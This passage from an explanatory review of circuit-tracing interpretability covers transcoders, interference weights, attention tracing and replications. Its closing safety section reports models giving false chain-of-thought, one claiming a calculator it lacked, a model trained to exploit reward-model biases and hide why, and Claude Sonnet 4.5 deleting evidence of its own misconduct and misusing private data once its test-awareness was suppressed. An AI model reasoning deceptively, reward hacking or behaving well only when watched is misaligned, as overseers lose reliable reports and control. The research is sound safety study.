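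The features Haiku shares across languages probably don't depend on English dominating the training text. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) trained models on different mixtures of languages and found shared circuits even in models with no English or no dominant language. Haiku's English default might still depend on the dominance of English.

### Connections that hold for every prompt

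Finding reused mechanisms by tracing one prompt after another is slow. Global weights should be more direct, because they connect features independently of any prompt. For these weights, Ameisen and colleagues use $V_{ij}$, the part of the virtual weight from feature $i$ to feature $j$ that passes through no attention head. $V_{ij}$ depends only on the trained directions, so a researcher can compute it without running the model on any text.

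Nearly every pair of features has a weight connecting them, whether or not the connection means anything. For example, one feature in the 18-layer model promotes the names of games, but when Ameisen and colleagues listed its strongest connections, they included features for peptides, car design, calendar dates and oil refinement.

The pentagon in the toy models shows where such connections come from. That network only has to pass five features through unchanged, so the ideal weights are 1 from each feature to itself and 0 between different features. But five features have to overlap in two dimensions, and the overlaps create extra connections that don't help the model. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) analyse the toy models this way in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* and call these connections interference weights.

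Interference weights do little damage as long as the two features they connect are rarely active together, so Haiku can have a great many of them. An attribution graph mostly avoids them because it includes only features that are active on the prompt. Olah, Turner and Conerly say this was the team's main reason for studying single prompts.

Ignoring small weights would not remove the interference, because useful weights and interference weights overlap in size. In some of the toy models, training a second network from a different random start distinguished them, since only the useful weights agreed between the two networks. Another test in the toy models was to remove each weight in turn and measure whether the network got worse. But a dictionary of 30 million features has hundreds of trillions of pairs, far too many to test one by one.

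Ameisen and colleagues therefore use a cheaper correction, based on how often two features are active together. If $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the activities of the two features and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many tokens, the expected residual attribution (ERA) is

$$V_{ij}^{\mathrm{ERA}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(a_j > 0)\,a_i\big]\,V_{ij}$$

The term $\mathbf{1}(a_j > 0)$ is 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise, so the formula counts the source's activity only when the target is active too. Weak activity is often hard to interpret, so the team prefers a version that gives more weight to tokens on which the target is strongly active. This is the target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA:

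$$V_{ij}^{\mathrm{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\,V_{ij}$$

Suppose a "say Austin" feature has activities of 2, 1, 0 and 0 on four tokens, and a Texas feature has activities of 3, 0, 0 and 0 and a virtual weight of 0.8 to "say Austin". The product of their activities averages 6/4 = 1.5, and the activity of "say Austin" averages 3/4 = 0.75, so TWERA is (1.5 / 0.75) × 0.8 = 1.6. A peptide feature with a virtual weight of 2 but activities of 0, 0, 5 and 0 has a TWERA of zero, because it is never active on the same token as "say Austin".

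After this correction, the game feature's strongest connections were to features for Ultimate frisbee, billiards, sudoku, blackjack and board games. That is a big improvement, but some of it comes from the averages alone. Features about games tend to be active in the same texts, and TWERA can rank such a pair highly even when the weight between them is tiny. TWERA also handles inhibition badly, because if one feature always prevents another from becoming active, the two are never active together and their TWERA is zero, however important the connection is. In Haiku, familiar names switch off the tendency to decline a question through connections of roughly this kind.

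Another solution is to study only the features that matter for one task. For addition, Ameisen and colleagues kept the features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums, and most of the remaining connections made sense. The "6 + 9" feature connects to features for totals ending in 15, 25 and so on, which presumably become active when the rough path indicates a total of about the right size. The feature for adding a number that ends in 9 also connects to "9 + 9" and "0 + 9". The graph for 36 + 59 is one part of a circuit that covers other sums, and the global weights show the rest.

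The global connections of the harmful-request features also made sense, but Ameisen and colleagues found most others hard to understand. One reason was interference. The other was that these global weights leave out the effects features often have on each other through attention heads.

### Interference in a one-layer model

In August 2026, Turner, Wu and Batson tested how far removing interference would help. For *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, they trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, small enough to measure its connections in detail. They replaced its MLP layer with a transcoder of 4,096 features and wrote out every connection between tokens, positions, features and outputs, which gave about 331 million virtual weights.

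They measured two properties of a weight. Its effectiveness is how much it changes the model's output probabilities. Its helpfulness is how much worse the model predicts text when they remove it, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. For a weight $w$ that acts directly on the score of token $j$, the effectiveness is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\;\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\big]$$

where $s$ is the activity of the source and $p_j$ the probability of the token. If token $j$ is almost impossible whenever the source is active, $p_j$ is close to zero and even a large weight has almost no effect.

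The weights from the token "IN" show this interference. The model can complete the capitalised word "ACETYLCHOLINE", in which "E" follows "IN". But the largest direct weight from "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this weight has an effect, it makes the prediction worse. Its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN", which promote plausible endings in capitals. Both ends of the connection are tokens rather than features from a dictionary, so badly chosen features can't be the cause of the interference.

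Some large weights are helpful and others are misleading. A feature for Chinese text had large weights that were helpful, but the largest weights of a feature that responds to the ends of French words promoted Arabic script. In general, the most effective weights were helpful, but further down the ranking helpful and harmful weights were mixed.

Turner and colleagues then removed weights, starting with the least effective. Removing 70% of them raised the prediction error by only about 0.01, from 3.38, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. However, removing 70% of the 331 million weights still leaves about 100 million, while the original model has only 2.9 million parameters. When they cut the weights to roughly that number, the model became much worse.

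A better measure of importance would probably not change this much. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, almost half were helpful on average. Most of these help very little, and the researchers estimate that 2.4% of the weights could provide 90% of the total helpfulness. But that is still about 8 million weights, and the estimate doesn't account for the effect of removing many weights at once.

Turner and colleagues conclude that removing interference is necessary but not sufficient for reading global circuits. They suspect that tokens and individual features are the wrong units, and that the model might look simpler when described in terms such as languages or parts of speech, though they have not shown this. For now, even a one-layer model has far more useful connections than anyone could read.

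### One word and many features

The choice of units also affects how general a mechanism appears to be. Ameisen and colleagues found no single feature that was active on all twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during". In the smallest dictionary, with 300,000 features, one feature was active on six of the twelve. In the largest, with 30 million, almost half of the "during" features were active on only one prompt.

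Haiku was the same model in every case and only the dictionary changed, so at least some of the narrowness must come from the dictionary. A larger dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones, which researchers call feature splitting. The sparsity penalty encourages this because it is lower for one active feature than for two. A small dictionary might describe a token with one feature for "during" and another for wartime history, while a large one has room for a single feature that covers "during" in texts about wars. In a related problem called feature absorption, a narrow feature takes over some cases from a broad one, which stops responding to them. For example, the broad feature might respond to American cities except New York and Los Angeles.

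Feature splitting makes reuse harder to detect. Suppose Haiku uses one mechanism to say "during" on two prompts, but the dictionary describes it with a different feature on each. A researcher looking for features shared by both graphs will find none and may conclude that the mechanisms differ. Lindsey and colleagues therefore call the generalisation they measured "only a lower bound". Supernodes make up for some of the splitting on a single prompt, but different narrow features may be active on the next one, so a researcher has to group them again.

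The lower bound assumes that a shared feature does the same job everywhere, which isn't always a safe assumption. Ten of the multilingual features were active on all three prompts without being influential in all three graphs, so activity alone can overstate reuse. Labels can also mislead. Ameisen and colleagues first judged a "6 + 9" feature from the texts alone and thought it represented any total ending in 5. They found the mistake only by using the grid of sums, and they expect such errors to be worse for features about refusal, which have no such grid. Swapping a feature between contexts is a better test, and the features for journal dates and opposites passed it.

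The "during" test can't rule out that Haiku has several separate ways of arriving at the word. Smaller dictionaries would give broader features but capture less of what the model computes. Ameisen and colleagues think the solution is a dictionary with several levels, in which a general feature for "during" could exist alongside the narrow ones. Other researchers have proposed versions of this, such as "Matryoshka" autoencoders.

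## How complete and how accurate the graphs are

The case studies so far come from prompts on which the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They call their published examples a biased sample, shaped by what their tools can detect, and think that even these examples show only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

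The figure of a quarter measures how often the researchers learned something they found satisfying, not how accurate the graphs are. A graph can be accurate but leave most of the computation unexplained, or it can suggest a neat explanation that is wrong. So we also need to know how much of the computation the graphs capture and whether the original model works the way they show. Most measurements of both come from the 18-layer research model, not from Haiku.

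### How much of the computation the features capture

Ameisen and colleagues measured the replacement model's 50% match with the 18-layer model only on tokens that the 18-layer model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. This removed the easy cases, so the replacement model would probably agree more often on ordinary text. The figure does not directly measure how well a replacement model matches Haiku.

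Reconstruction error, the share of the MLP outputs that the features fail to reproduce, is available for both models. In November 2026, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, reported a similar measure for a CLT that ByteDance trained on Qwen3-8B:

| Model | Features in the CLT | Active per token | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer research model | 10 million | 88 | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |
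| Qwen3-8B | 1.2 million | 360 | 27.1% |

The rows are only roughly comparable, because the models, training text and exact measures differ. The percentages are based on squared distances, which makes the errors look smaller than they are. An error of 21.7% means the gap between the real and predicted output is about 47% as large as the output's typical variation.

The CLT's errors on Qwen3-8B are largest in the middle layers. When Zhuo and colleagues allowed ten active features in each of the 36 layers, over 40% of the variance in layers 15 to 19 remained unexplained, compared with less than 4% in the last layer. Their new method keeps the same total but lets the number vary between layers. The middle layers received more features, but the error in layers 15 to 19 fell by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points. Ameisen and colleagues had found the more abstract features in the middle layers of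 their models, so graphs may be least complete in the layers of most interest to researchers.

Making the replacement model better at imitating the original's output doesn't necessarily improve the graphs. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, who compared transcoders on GPT-2, trained one set further so that the replacement model's predictions would match the original's more closely. The difference between the two models' predictions fell by about 40%, but the graphs' replacement score got slightly worse, dropping from 0.723 to 0.705.

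Sometimes error nodes hide the mechanism a graph is meant to show. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware that searches for passwords, with the letters scrambled to get past its safeguards, and Haiku refused. The graph contained features related to refusal, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers couldn't find out how Haiku had recognised the request. A CLT learns from typical text, so it is likely to do badly on text this strange. This is a serious limitation for studying jailbreaks, many of which use deliberately strange text.

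Graphs also omit inactive features, even when their inactivity matters. Haiku names Michael Jordan's sport partly because its "can't answer" features are switched off. A graph of the active features can't show this unless a researcher already suspects it and adds the missing features by hand. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing the question about Jordan with the one about the invented Michael Batkin, and looking at features active on at least one of the two. This works when there is an obvious prompt to compare with. Otherwise, the researcher has to search through tens of millions of inactive features, nearly all of them irrelevant. As future work, they suggest looking for features that would become active if a single other feature were removed.

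### What frozen attention leaves out

Ameisen and colleagues found that freezing the attention weights made their graphs "essentially useless" for many prompts, though it does little harm if the interesting part of the computation happens elsewhere.

Given the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". In the graph, features for the earlier "Sally" promote the same word at the end. The graph doesn't show why the attention heads picked out "Sally" rather than another word, which is the part that needs explaining. Anthropic's researchers had explained this kind of copying in tiny models in 2021, so on this prompt the new method explains less than their earlier work did.

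Another prompt is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph traces Haiku's answer, "B", back to the letter B in the question, but doesn't show how Haiku identified 1945 as the correct year.

Four months after the original papers, Anthropic published a fix in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025). The paper splits each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, as the harm-pressure study later did. The researchers also needed to know which heads were responsible for each edge in a graph. Transcoders made this difficult because a transcoder feature can affect another feature several layers later through any chain of heads in between. If each layer has 20 heads and a chain can also skip a layer, there are 21⁵, or about 4 million, possible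 chains across five layers.

Kamath and colleagues avoided this by building the graphs from sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer. Each edge then crosses only one layer, so no chain can contain more than one head. The contribution of head $h$ to the edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$f_s\, f_t\,\left(d_t \cdot W_O^h W_V^h\, d_s\right) A^h_{ts}$$

where $f$ is a feature's activity, $d$ its direction, and $A^h_{ts}$ the weight that the head gives to the source's position when it updates the target's. The price is that effects through the MLP layers are no longer linear. Transcoders had solved exactly that problem, so the repair gives up some of the clarity of the original graphs to gain an account of attention.

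On the Aunt Sally prompt, the heads that copied "Sally" attended both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Earlier in the text, other heads had marked "Sally" as the name of an aunt by attending from first names to the titles before them. The researchers then suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", but only in their effect on attention in roughly 3% to 10% of the heads. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. The researchers had to change so many heads partly because others seemed to compensate. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, changing fewer than half as many was enough.

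The method also filled a gap in the study of opposites. Kamath and colleagues found that a limited set of attention heads turns "small" into "large", and that features for opposites help determine where those heads attend. When they suppressed those features on the French prompt, Haiku began to suggest synonyms of "small".

In one example, Haiku is asked whether a banana is yellow. Some attention heads attend to "banana" when the stated colour fits, and others do so when it doesn't. These two sets of heads lead to "Yes" and "No" respectively. The researchers had expected Haiku to work out the colour of a banana and compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. When they replaced a yellow feature with a red one only where it enters these heads, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seem to check sums. Asked whether 18 + 5 = 23, Haiku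 apparently finds the difference between 18 and 23 and compares it with the 5, rather than adding 18 and 5 first. A graph with frozen attention would miss the difference between the "Yes" and "No" banana cases, because the features on "banana" that feed into the answer are similar in both and mainly the heads that carry them differ.

The graphs still have gaps. On the World War II question, the attention heads find the right option partly through "correct answer" features on 1945, but error nodes hide much of how those features arise. The method also explains each position's score separately, although positions compete for a head's attention and a head may attend to one word mainly because all the others scored low.

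### Looking at attention heads across many texts

An explanation based on one prompt can also mislead about what a head does in general. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a tool for examining a head's behaviour across a large collection of texts. When the researchers used it on the head that selects answers to multiple-choice questions, none of the texts on which the head was most active contained such a question. More broadly, the head seems to find content that the model has marked as relevant and copy it when the model is about to mention it. The researchers' best guess is that this is a single behaviour, but they aren't fully convinced and have no description precise enough to test.

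Another head clearly has several functions. Earlier work found that it helps track the length of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. Luger and colleagues found that it also connects the parts of long words and the two parts into which the model splits years, such as "1" and "776". Unexpectedly, the head attends strongly for the years 1000 to 1986 but not for later ones, which the researchers discovered only by trying each year.

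A third head tends to attend from a country to something that doesn't belong there. In 185 test sentences that each listed four cities in a country and one foreign city, it attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others 98% of the time. The pattern was much less clear in ordinary text. In one case, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a". The words alone don't explain this, but an earlier head had written features for Zambia, the subject of the text, onto that "a".

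Luger and colleagues say that nobody yet has a good equivalent of transcoders for attention. A transcoder feature writes in a single direction, but an attention head can write in many, so one head can do several unrelated jobs on its own. They also suspect that some behaviours are spread over several heads, but they have no confirmed example in a real language model. Even a head with only one job may be too complicated to describe with a few directions.

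Researchers outside Anthropic have nevertheless tried to build such an equivalent. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) describes Lorsa, which replaces attention heads with a larger set of simpler units, only a few of which are active at a time. Lorsa and transcoders together produced a clear graph of induction in a two-layer model, but the model was too limited to show anything more interesting. By April 2026, the research group OpenMOSS had extended this to Qwen3-1.7B. In *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced that anyone could generate these graphs on Neuronpedia, with attention units as nodes and a list of the feature pairs that direct each one.

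Luger and colleagues criticise Lorsa and similar methods for splitting one simple behaviour into many units. This happens because each unit writes in only one direction, while a head that copies whatever word it attends to needs a great many directions. They add that it is still hard to interpret where each unit attends.

### Whether the original model takes the same steps

A graph could include every MLP output and every attention weight and still be wrong about how the model works. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) compares this to sorting, where many algorithms produce the same sorted list. A feature dictionary that only describes a model's activity can be awkward but not misleading in this way. A transcoder replaces part of the computation, so it can get the right result by a different method. Olah admits he underestimated how big a change this was when the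 field adopted transcoders.

Ameisen and colleagues tested how well their graphs predict the effects of interventions. For 20 prompts, they switched off each feature in the graph in turn and measured how much the later features changed in the original model. The rank correlation between these changes and the graph's predictions was 0.72, which is fairly good. Few features with a large predicted influence had no effect.

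But constrained patching guarantees part of this agreement, because it makes direct effects within the patched layers follow from the graph's own calculations. The original model's behaviour can differ from the graph's predictions only in later layers, where mechanisms missing from the graph may overwhelm the predicted effect, or the predicted chain of steps may not exist. The patched range in this test covered only a few layers, so many of the comparisons could have failed, but 0.72 probably overstates how well the graphs predict effects that weren't guaranteed.

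A stricter test is to make the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, then compare the effects. One layer later, the cosine similarity between the two sets of effects was about 0.8, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 no relation. The normalised squared error was about 0.4, close to the minimum possible at that similarity (1 − 0.8² = 0.36), so the sizes of the effects were about right at that layer.

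After several more layers, the effects in the two models gradually became less similar in direction, and their sizes could differ wildly. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the sizes go wrong because the local replacement model freezes the rescaling of the residual stream, which normally limits large changes. A lower reconstruction error doesn't guarantee a more faithful graph, since larger dictionaries reproduce the model's ordinary activity better but did slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on size.

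The interventions in the case studies worked well despite this because they are a much less demanding test. The researchers change whole groups of features in the most responsive layers and check only whether the result goes in the expected direction. In principle, a graph predicts how changing any feature at any layer would affect every other feature, but nobody has confirmed the graphs at that level of detail.

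### How a transcoder can learn the wrong method

Olah's note shows how a transcoder can diverge from the original network in a very simple case. The original network outputs the absolute value of each number in a list, using one neuron for positive values and one for negative values. A transcoder trained on random lists learns the same method. Olah then repeated one list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else, many times in the training data. The transcoder learned a feature that activates on this list and produces the whole answer at once, although the original network processes the list like any other.

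The sparsity penalty favours memorising, because one active feature incurs a smaller penalty than three. Memorising causes errors when the input changes slightly. Suppose the memorised feature has the value $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2$ and writes this value to the first three outputs. On (1, 1, 1) it correctly gives (1, 1, 1). On (1, 1, 0.9) the right answer is (1, 1, 0.9), but the feature on its own gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.9), because it makes each output depend on all three inputs.

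This suggests fixing the problem by training the transcoder to match both the original's outputs and how those outputs respond to small changes in its inputs. In the toy example, this removed the memorised feature and left the others slightly distorted. Olah calls the work very preliminary. He also doubts that a transcoder should match a real model's responses perfectly, because some of those responses are probably side effects of superposition.

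CLTs have another weakness, because their features can write directly to later layers. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledged this in 2025 with the Copenhagen prompt, where the CLT's graph hid a possible chain of steps. They also pointed out that even a CLT with no error on its training data might have learned a different method from the underlying model's. They didn't show whether training actively favours such shortcuts.

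*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that it does. Its main evidence is a two-layer network that the researchers built by hand, so they knew exactly how it worked. The network takes four inputs, each true (1) or false (−1), and computes

$$(a \;\mathrm{XOR}\; b)\;\mathrm{AND}\;(c \;\mathrm{XOR}\; d)$$

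where XOR means that exactly one of the two inputs is true. The first layer has four neurons, one for each way in which either XOR can be true. For instance, $\mathrm{ReLU}(a - b - 1)$ is 1 if $a$ is true and $b$ is false, and 0 otherwise. The second layer has one neuron, which adds up these four results and subtracts 1, so it is active only if both XORs are true. The answer therefore takes two steps, and the second depends on the first.

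The researchers trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the output of both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer features. Four first-layer features each activated on one of the four input combinations for which the answer is true, and wrote that answer directly to the second layer's output. Four more features covered the cases in which one of the XORs is false. The CLT had replaced a two-step calculation with a lookup table. Separate transcoders for each layer recovered the real second step.

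The CLT's graph would lead to a wrong prediction here, because the connection between the two layers plays no part in the CLT's version. If a researcher cut that connection, the original network would no longer get the answer.

The penalty on active features favours early features that write to many later layers, whether or not the original model works that way. The usual CLT penalty treats all of a feature's directions as one long vector, so writing to another layer adds little to it. Suppose two features write to different layers, each with an activity of 1 and a direction of length 1. If the constant $c$ is also 1, their total penalty is 2 × tanh(1) ≈ 1.52. A single feature that writes the same amount to both layers has a combined length of √2 and a penalty of only tanh(√2) ≈ 0.89.

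The evidence from real language models is weaker, because nobody knows their true circuits. In a CLT for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while separate transcoders trained on the same model had similar numbers across layers. In graphs for Gemma-2 2B, nearly all of the CLT's contribution to the output came from the first two layers, while the contribution of separate transcoders was spread fairly evenly across layers. Zhuo and colleagues saw a related pattern in Qwen3-8B, where the early layers received more features than their low error seemed to justify and the last layer received fewer than one on average. These patterns are expected if CLTs skip steps, but they could also arise when a CLT correctly merges a feature that persists through many layers.

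The two kinds of transcoder can also suggest different explanations for the same behaviour. In the text of the MIT licence, a common software licence, Gemma-2 2B correctly predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The graph built with separate transcoders combined features for forms of the word "sell" with features for lists of present-tense verbs. Suppressing the verb-list features in the model changed "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers had made up. The CLT had no counterpart to these features. Its graph connected the individual words almost directly to "sell", as if the model had simply memorised the sentence.

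The verb-list features clearly can affect the model's output, which favours the first explanation. But Che and Li showed with entity features that steering can reveal an influence that a feature hardly has in normal use. So the CLT might still be right about this sentence, and the separate transcoders might have added a step that the model doesn't take. The researchers suggest penalising each layer's direction separately or limiting how many layers a feature can write to, but they haven't systematically tested either.

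If CLTs are biased towards shortcuts, the Texas step in Haiku's graph for the Dallas prompt is more reliable than the direct edge from Dallas to "say Austin". The CLT found the Texas step even though training rewards skipping such steps, and the swap experiments support it independently. The direct edge may be a real shortcut or several steps that the CLT has merged into one.

Olah distinguishes whether a transcoder has the right mechanism from whether it describes that mechanism in the simplest way, so a mismatch does not always mean that a graph is wrong. Addition may be a case where the mechanism is right but the description is not the simplest. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that language models represent numbers along a helix and seem to add them by a kind of rotation, whereas Haiku's graphs contain separate lookup features for different pairs of digits. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues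 say that transcoders can "shatter" such geometric structures, because training rewards them for preserving information but not its shape. The lookup features may still predict the right answers by the right mechanism, just as a long list of points can describe a circle.

### Replications and open tools

Several groups rebuilt the method within months. A fellowship programme at Anthropic produced the circuit-tracer library, the research organisation EleutherAI released a library called Attribute, and the interpretability company Goodfire built a version for internal use. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that these versions reproduced many of the original findings, including both the two-step path and the shortcut on a Dallas prompt in Gemma-2 2B. The graphs generally made sense, but they had missing pieces and parts that nobody could interpret.

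Some of the new results concern grammar. The fragment "Because the suspect changed the file" is ambiguous, because "the file" could be the object of "changed" or the subject of the next clause. Llama-3.2 1B has features that track where clauses end, and altering them changes how the model continues the sentence.

Other results were harder to interpret. Goodfire studied how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" and found features that promote larger numbers, as Dunefsky and colleagues had. It also found a feature that promotes even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with this task. In another case, models completing a rhyme with "bent" used features for words that end in "-nt", "-en" and even "-es". Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues can't tell whether the models combine such loose rules or the transcoders have split up a more precise rule.

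The replications are good evidence that the method doesn't depend on Anthropic's own models or software. They are much weaker evidence that the graphs are faithful, because all the groups used transcoders, so their graphs could share the same transcoder errors. Comparing CLTs with separate transcoders, as the 2026 paper did, is more informative because the two have different biases.

The tools have continued to spread. *CLT-Forge* (2026) is an open library for training CLTs and building graphs from them, and ByteDance released the weights of its CLT for Qwen3-8B. Lin and Chanin announced in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (June 2026) that Neuronpedia offered HeadVis for more than 36,000 attention heads in 37 models.

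Researchers have also extended the method beyond text. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to Gemma-3-4b-it, which accepts images and text, but still relies on human experts to turn each graph into a final circuit. *DifFRACT* (2026) uses transcoders to trace circuits in FLUX.1, a model that generates images. At the three depths tested, transcoders reproduced the MLP outputs about as well as, or slightly better than, sparse autoencoders with the same number of active features.

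## Studies aimed at safety problems

A partial explanation is useful for understanding how Haiku adds two numbers, but much less useful for checking whether a model deceives people, because the deception could be in the missing part. Lindsey and colleagues think attribution graphs may eventually help with such checks, but they warn that the 2025 method could easily miss the computation that matters. They say that finding nothing wrong with a model should only modestly reduce the suspicion that it is dangerous. They still tried the method on two safety problems, misleading written reasoning and a hidden goal.

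### Written reasoning that does not match the computation

Haiku's false account of how it added 36 and 59 came after its answer. Models also write out reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. This helps only if the text reflects what the model is doing. Lindsey and colleagues compared one problem where the text matched the model's computation with two where it did not.

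One problem required the square root of 0.64, and the graph shows that Haiku found it from the square root of 64. The others required the cosine of 23,423, which Haiku can't work out directly. In one case it gave a number and claimed to have used a calculator, although it had none. The researchers saw no sign of a calculation in the graph and concluded that Haiku was probably guessing. They can't rule out a computation that the graph missed, and Haiku might, for example, favour numbers near 1 or −1, where the cosines of random angles most often fall.

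In the other cosine case, the user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. Haiku had to find the cosine and then multiply it by 5, and it gave the cosine as 0.8. In the graph, features for the user's 4 and for the upcoming multiplication by 5 lead to features labelled "4 / 5 → 0.8", which promote an answer starting with 8. So Haiku had divided the user's answer by 5 and presented the result as a cosine. The true value, with the angle in radians, is about 0.755, so a rough check might miss the error.

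Suppressing any group of features in this graph weakened the groups downstream. When the researchers suppressed the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5, Haiku's answer moved away from 0.8.

The researchers also changed the answer that the user suggested. On the cosine problem, Haiku's reasoning consistently ended at the new number. On the square-root problem, Haiku sometimes second-guessed itself but always got the right answer. This is the clearest evidence that the hint determined one answer and not the other, and it requires no access to the model's internals. Earlier studies of misleading reasoning had used similar changes to the prompt. The attribution graph also shows how the hint affected the cosine answer, which was through a division that Haiku presented as trigonometry.

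Lindsey and colleagues had a clear guess about the result before they began, so the study doesn't show that graphs would expose false reasoning that nobody suspected. They also call the example somewhat artificial. The graph doesn't explain why Haiku used the hint, because that depends on attention.

### A goal that is active in every conversation

The hidden-goal study used a variant of Haiku that Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and others had trained to misbehave. Its goal was to get high scores from reward models, the networks that rate a model's replies during training. Reward models have flaws, which a model can learn to exploit instead of giving better replies.

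*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), which reports a later audit of the same model, describes two stages of training. The first stage trained the model on made-up documents about a non-existent Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. The second taught it to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal why. The model also began to act on biases that appeared only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned to please reward models in general.

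Lindsey and colleagues trained a CLT with 10 million features on pretraining text that included the made-up documents but no conversations. In this text, one feature responds almost only to the Oxford study and its biases. The researchers then gave the model 100 short questions and statements, each formatted as a conversation between a human and an assistant, and the feature was active on all 100. Without this format, it was active on only one, a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris, which makes sense because one of the biases concerns poems. Five related features were active in 19% to 100% of the conversations and in at most 3% of the unformatted texts.

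The model therefore represented the biases whenever it acted as the assistant, whatever the topic. The researchers could see this from the features' activity alone. They used attribution graphs to find out what the features do in particular replies, then suppressed them:

| Behaviour | Trained directly? | Normally | Features suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a rhyme about the poem it has just written (a "meta-poem") | No | About 48% | About 12% |
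| Ending a list of law schools with advice to call 911 | No | 42% | 6% |
| Ending the same list with advice to vote | Yes | 56% | 0% |
| Naming the best ingredient for soup | Yes | "Chocolate" | "Vegetables" |

In the soup graph, unlike the others, the path through the reward-model features is weak. Features for things like herbs, which are active in recipes without chocolate, promote "chocolate" more strongly. The researchers think direct training gave the model a habit of mentioning chocolate in any recipe, separate from the general goal. When they pushed the goal's features below zero, the output switched to "vegetables". This shows that the goal still had some influence, but pushing features below zero can do more than remove their normal effect.

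This result is more impressive than the cosine study's, because the features predicted the model's behaviour on biases that nobody had trained it to act on. But the researchers knew the goal in advance, and the CLT was trained on the same documents as the model. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model might have neither advantage.

### Signs of a test in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Later in 2025, Anthropic examined Claude Sonnet 4.5's internals before releasing it. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes this as the first such audit of a frontier model, as far as the company knows. During training, the model had increasingly remarked that it was being tested, and models rarely do anything harmful when they say this. Developers can discard test runs that contain such remarks, but a model may also recognise a test without saying so and behave better because of it.

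The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer. Using tests that tempt the model to misbehave, they compared how active its features were early in fine-tuning and in the finished model. Features for fake or suspicious content, fictional content, machine-generated text and discussions of AI safety were among those whose activity grew most. On one set of invented scenarios, the researchers measured features only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks about being tested could not have caused the growth there.

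They then suppressed 14 directions, one at a time, at every token. Ten were dictionary features, including the four that had grown. The other four came from subtracting the model's activity on one prompt from its activity on another, such as "The following is a real scenario" from "The following is a fictional scenario".

Without suppression, Sonnet 4.5 described the invented scenarios as tests more than 80% of the time and misbehaved in none of the 100. Suppressing any of the 14 directions made such descriptions considerably less common. Misbehaviour rose to at most 8% or 9%, and was between 0% and 5% for most directions. When the researchers suppressed ten random features equally strongly, the model never misbehaved, so general damage from the intervention probably doesn't fully explain the increase. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved about 11% of the time without suppression.

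Misbehaviour rose from zero to a few percent in scenarios that invite the model to sabotage research, but stayed at zero in scenarios about financial crime.

In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could delete evidence of its own misconduct during a maintenance window, when the system would not record the deletion. The model normally refused without mentioning a test, but it deleted the files when researchers suppressed a direction in its activations that represents being tested. This suggests that unspoken awareness of being tested had contributed to the refusal, though Anthropic notes that the intervention might also have impaired the model's reasoning.

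In longer audits, suppressing the "fake or suspicious content" feature led the model to use private data marked "do not use", even as it acknowledged that this broke the rules. In most of the added misbehaviour, the model went along with harmful instructions, and the researchers did not see it pursue harmful goals of its own.

Steering can exaggerate a feature's normal influence, so Anthropic also tested whether the features predict behaviour without steering, using 1,000 replies from an earlier version of the model. Among replies that did not mention a test, the features' activity distinguished good behaviour from bad only slightly better than chance. Evaluation awareness in this form may therefore explain only a small part of why the model behaves well in one run and badly in another.

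Anthropic did not trace how recognising a test changes the model's behaviour, leaving that to future work. It suggests that the mechanism might be harmless, for example if noticing a test simply reminds the model of its ethical principles.

### Activation oracles

A feature dictionary produces a list of features that someone has to interpret. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models, called oracles, to answer questions in plain English about another model's activations. In their experiments, each oracle started as a copy of the model it would examine.

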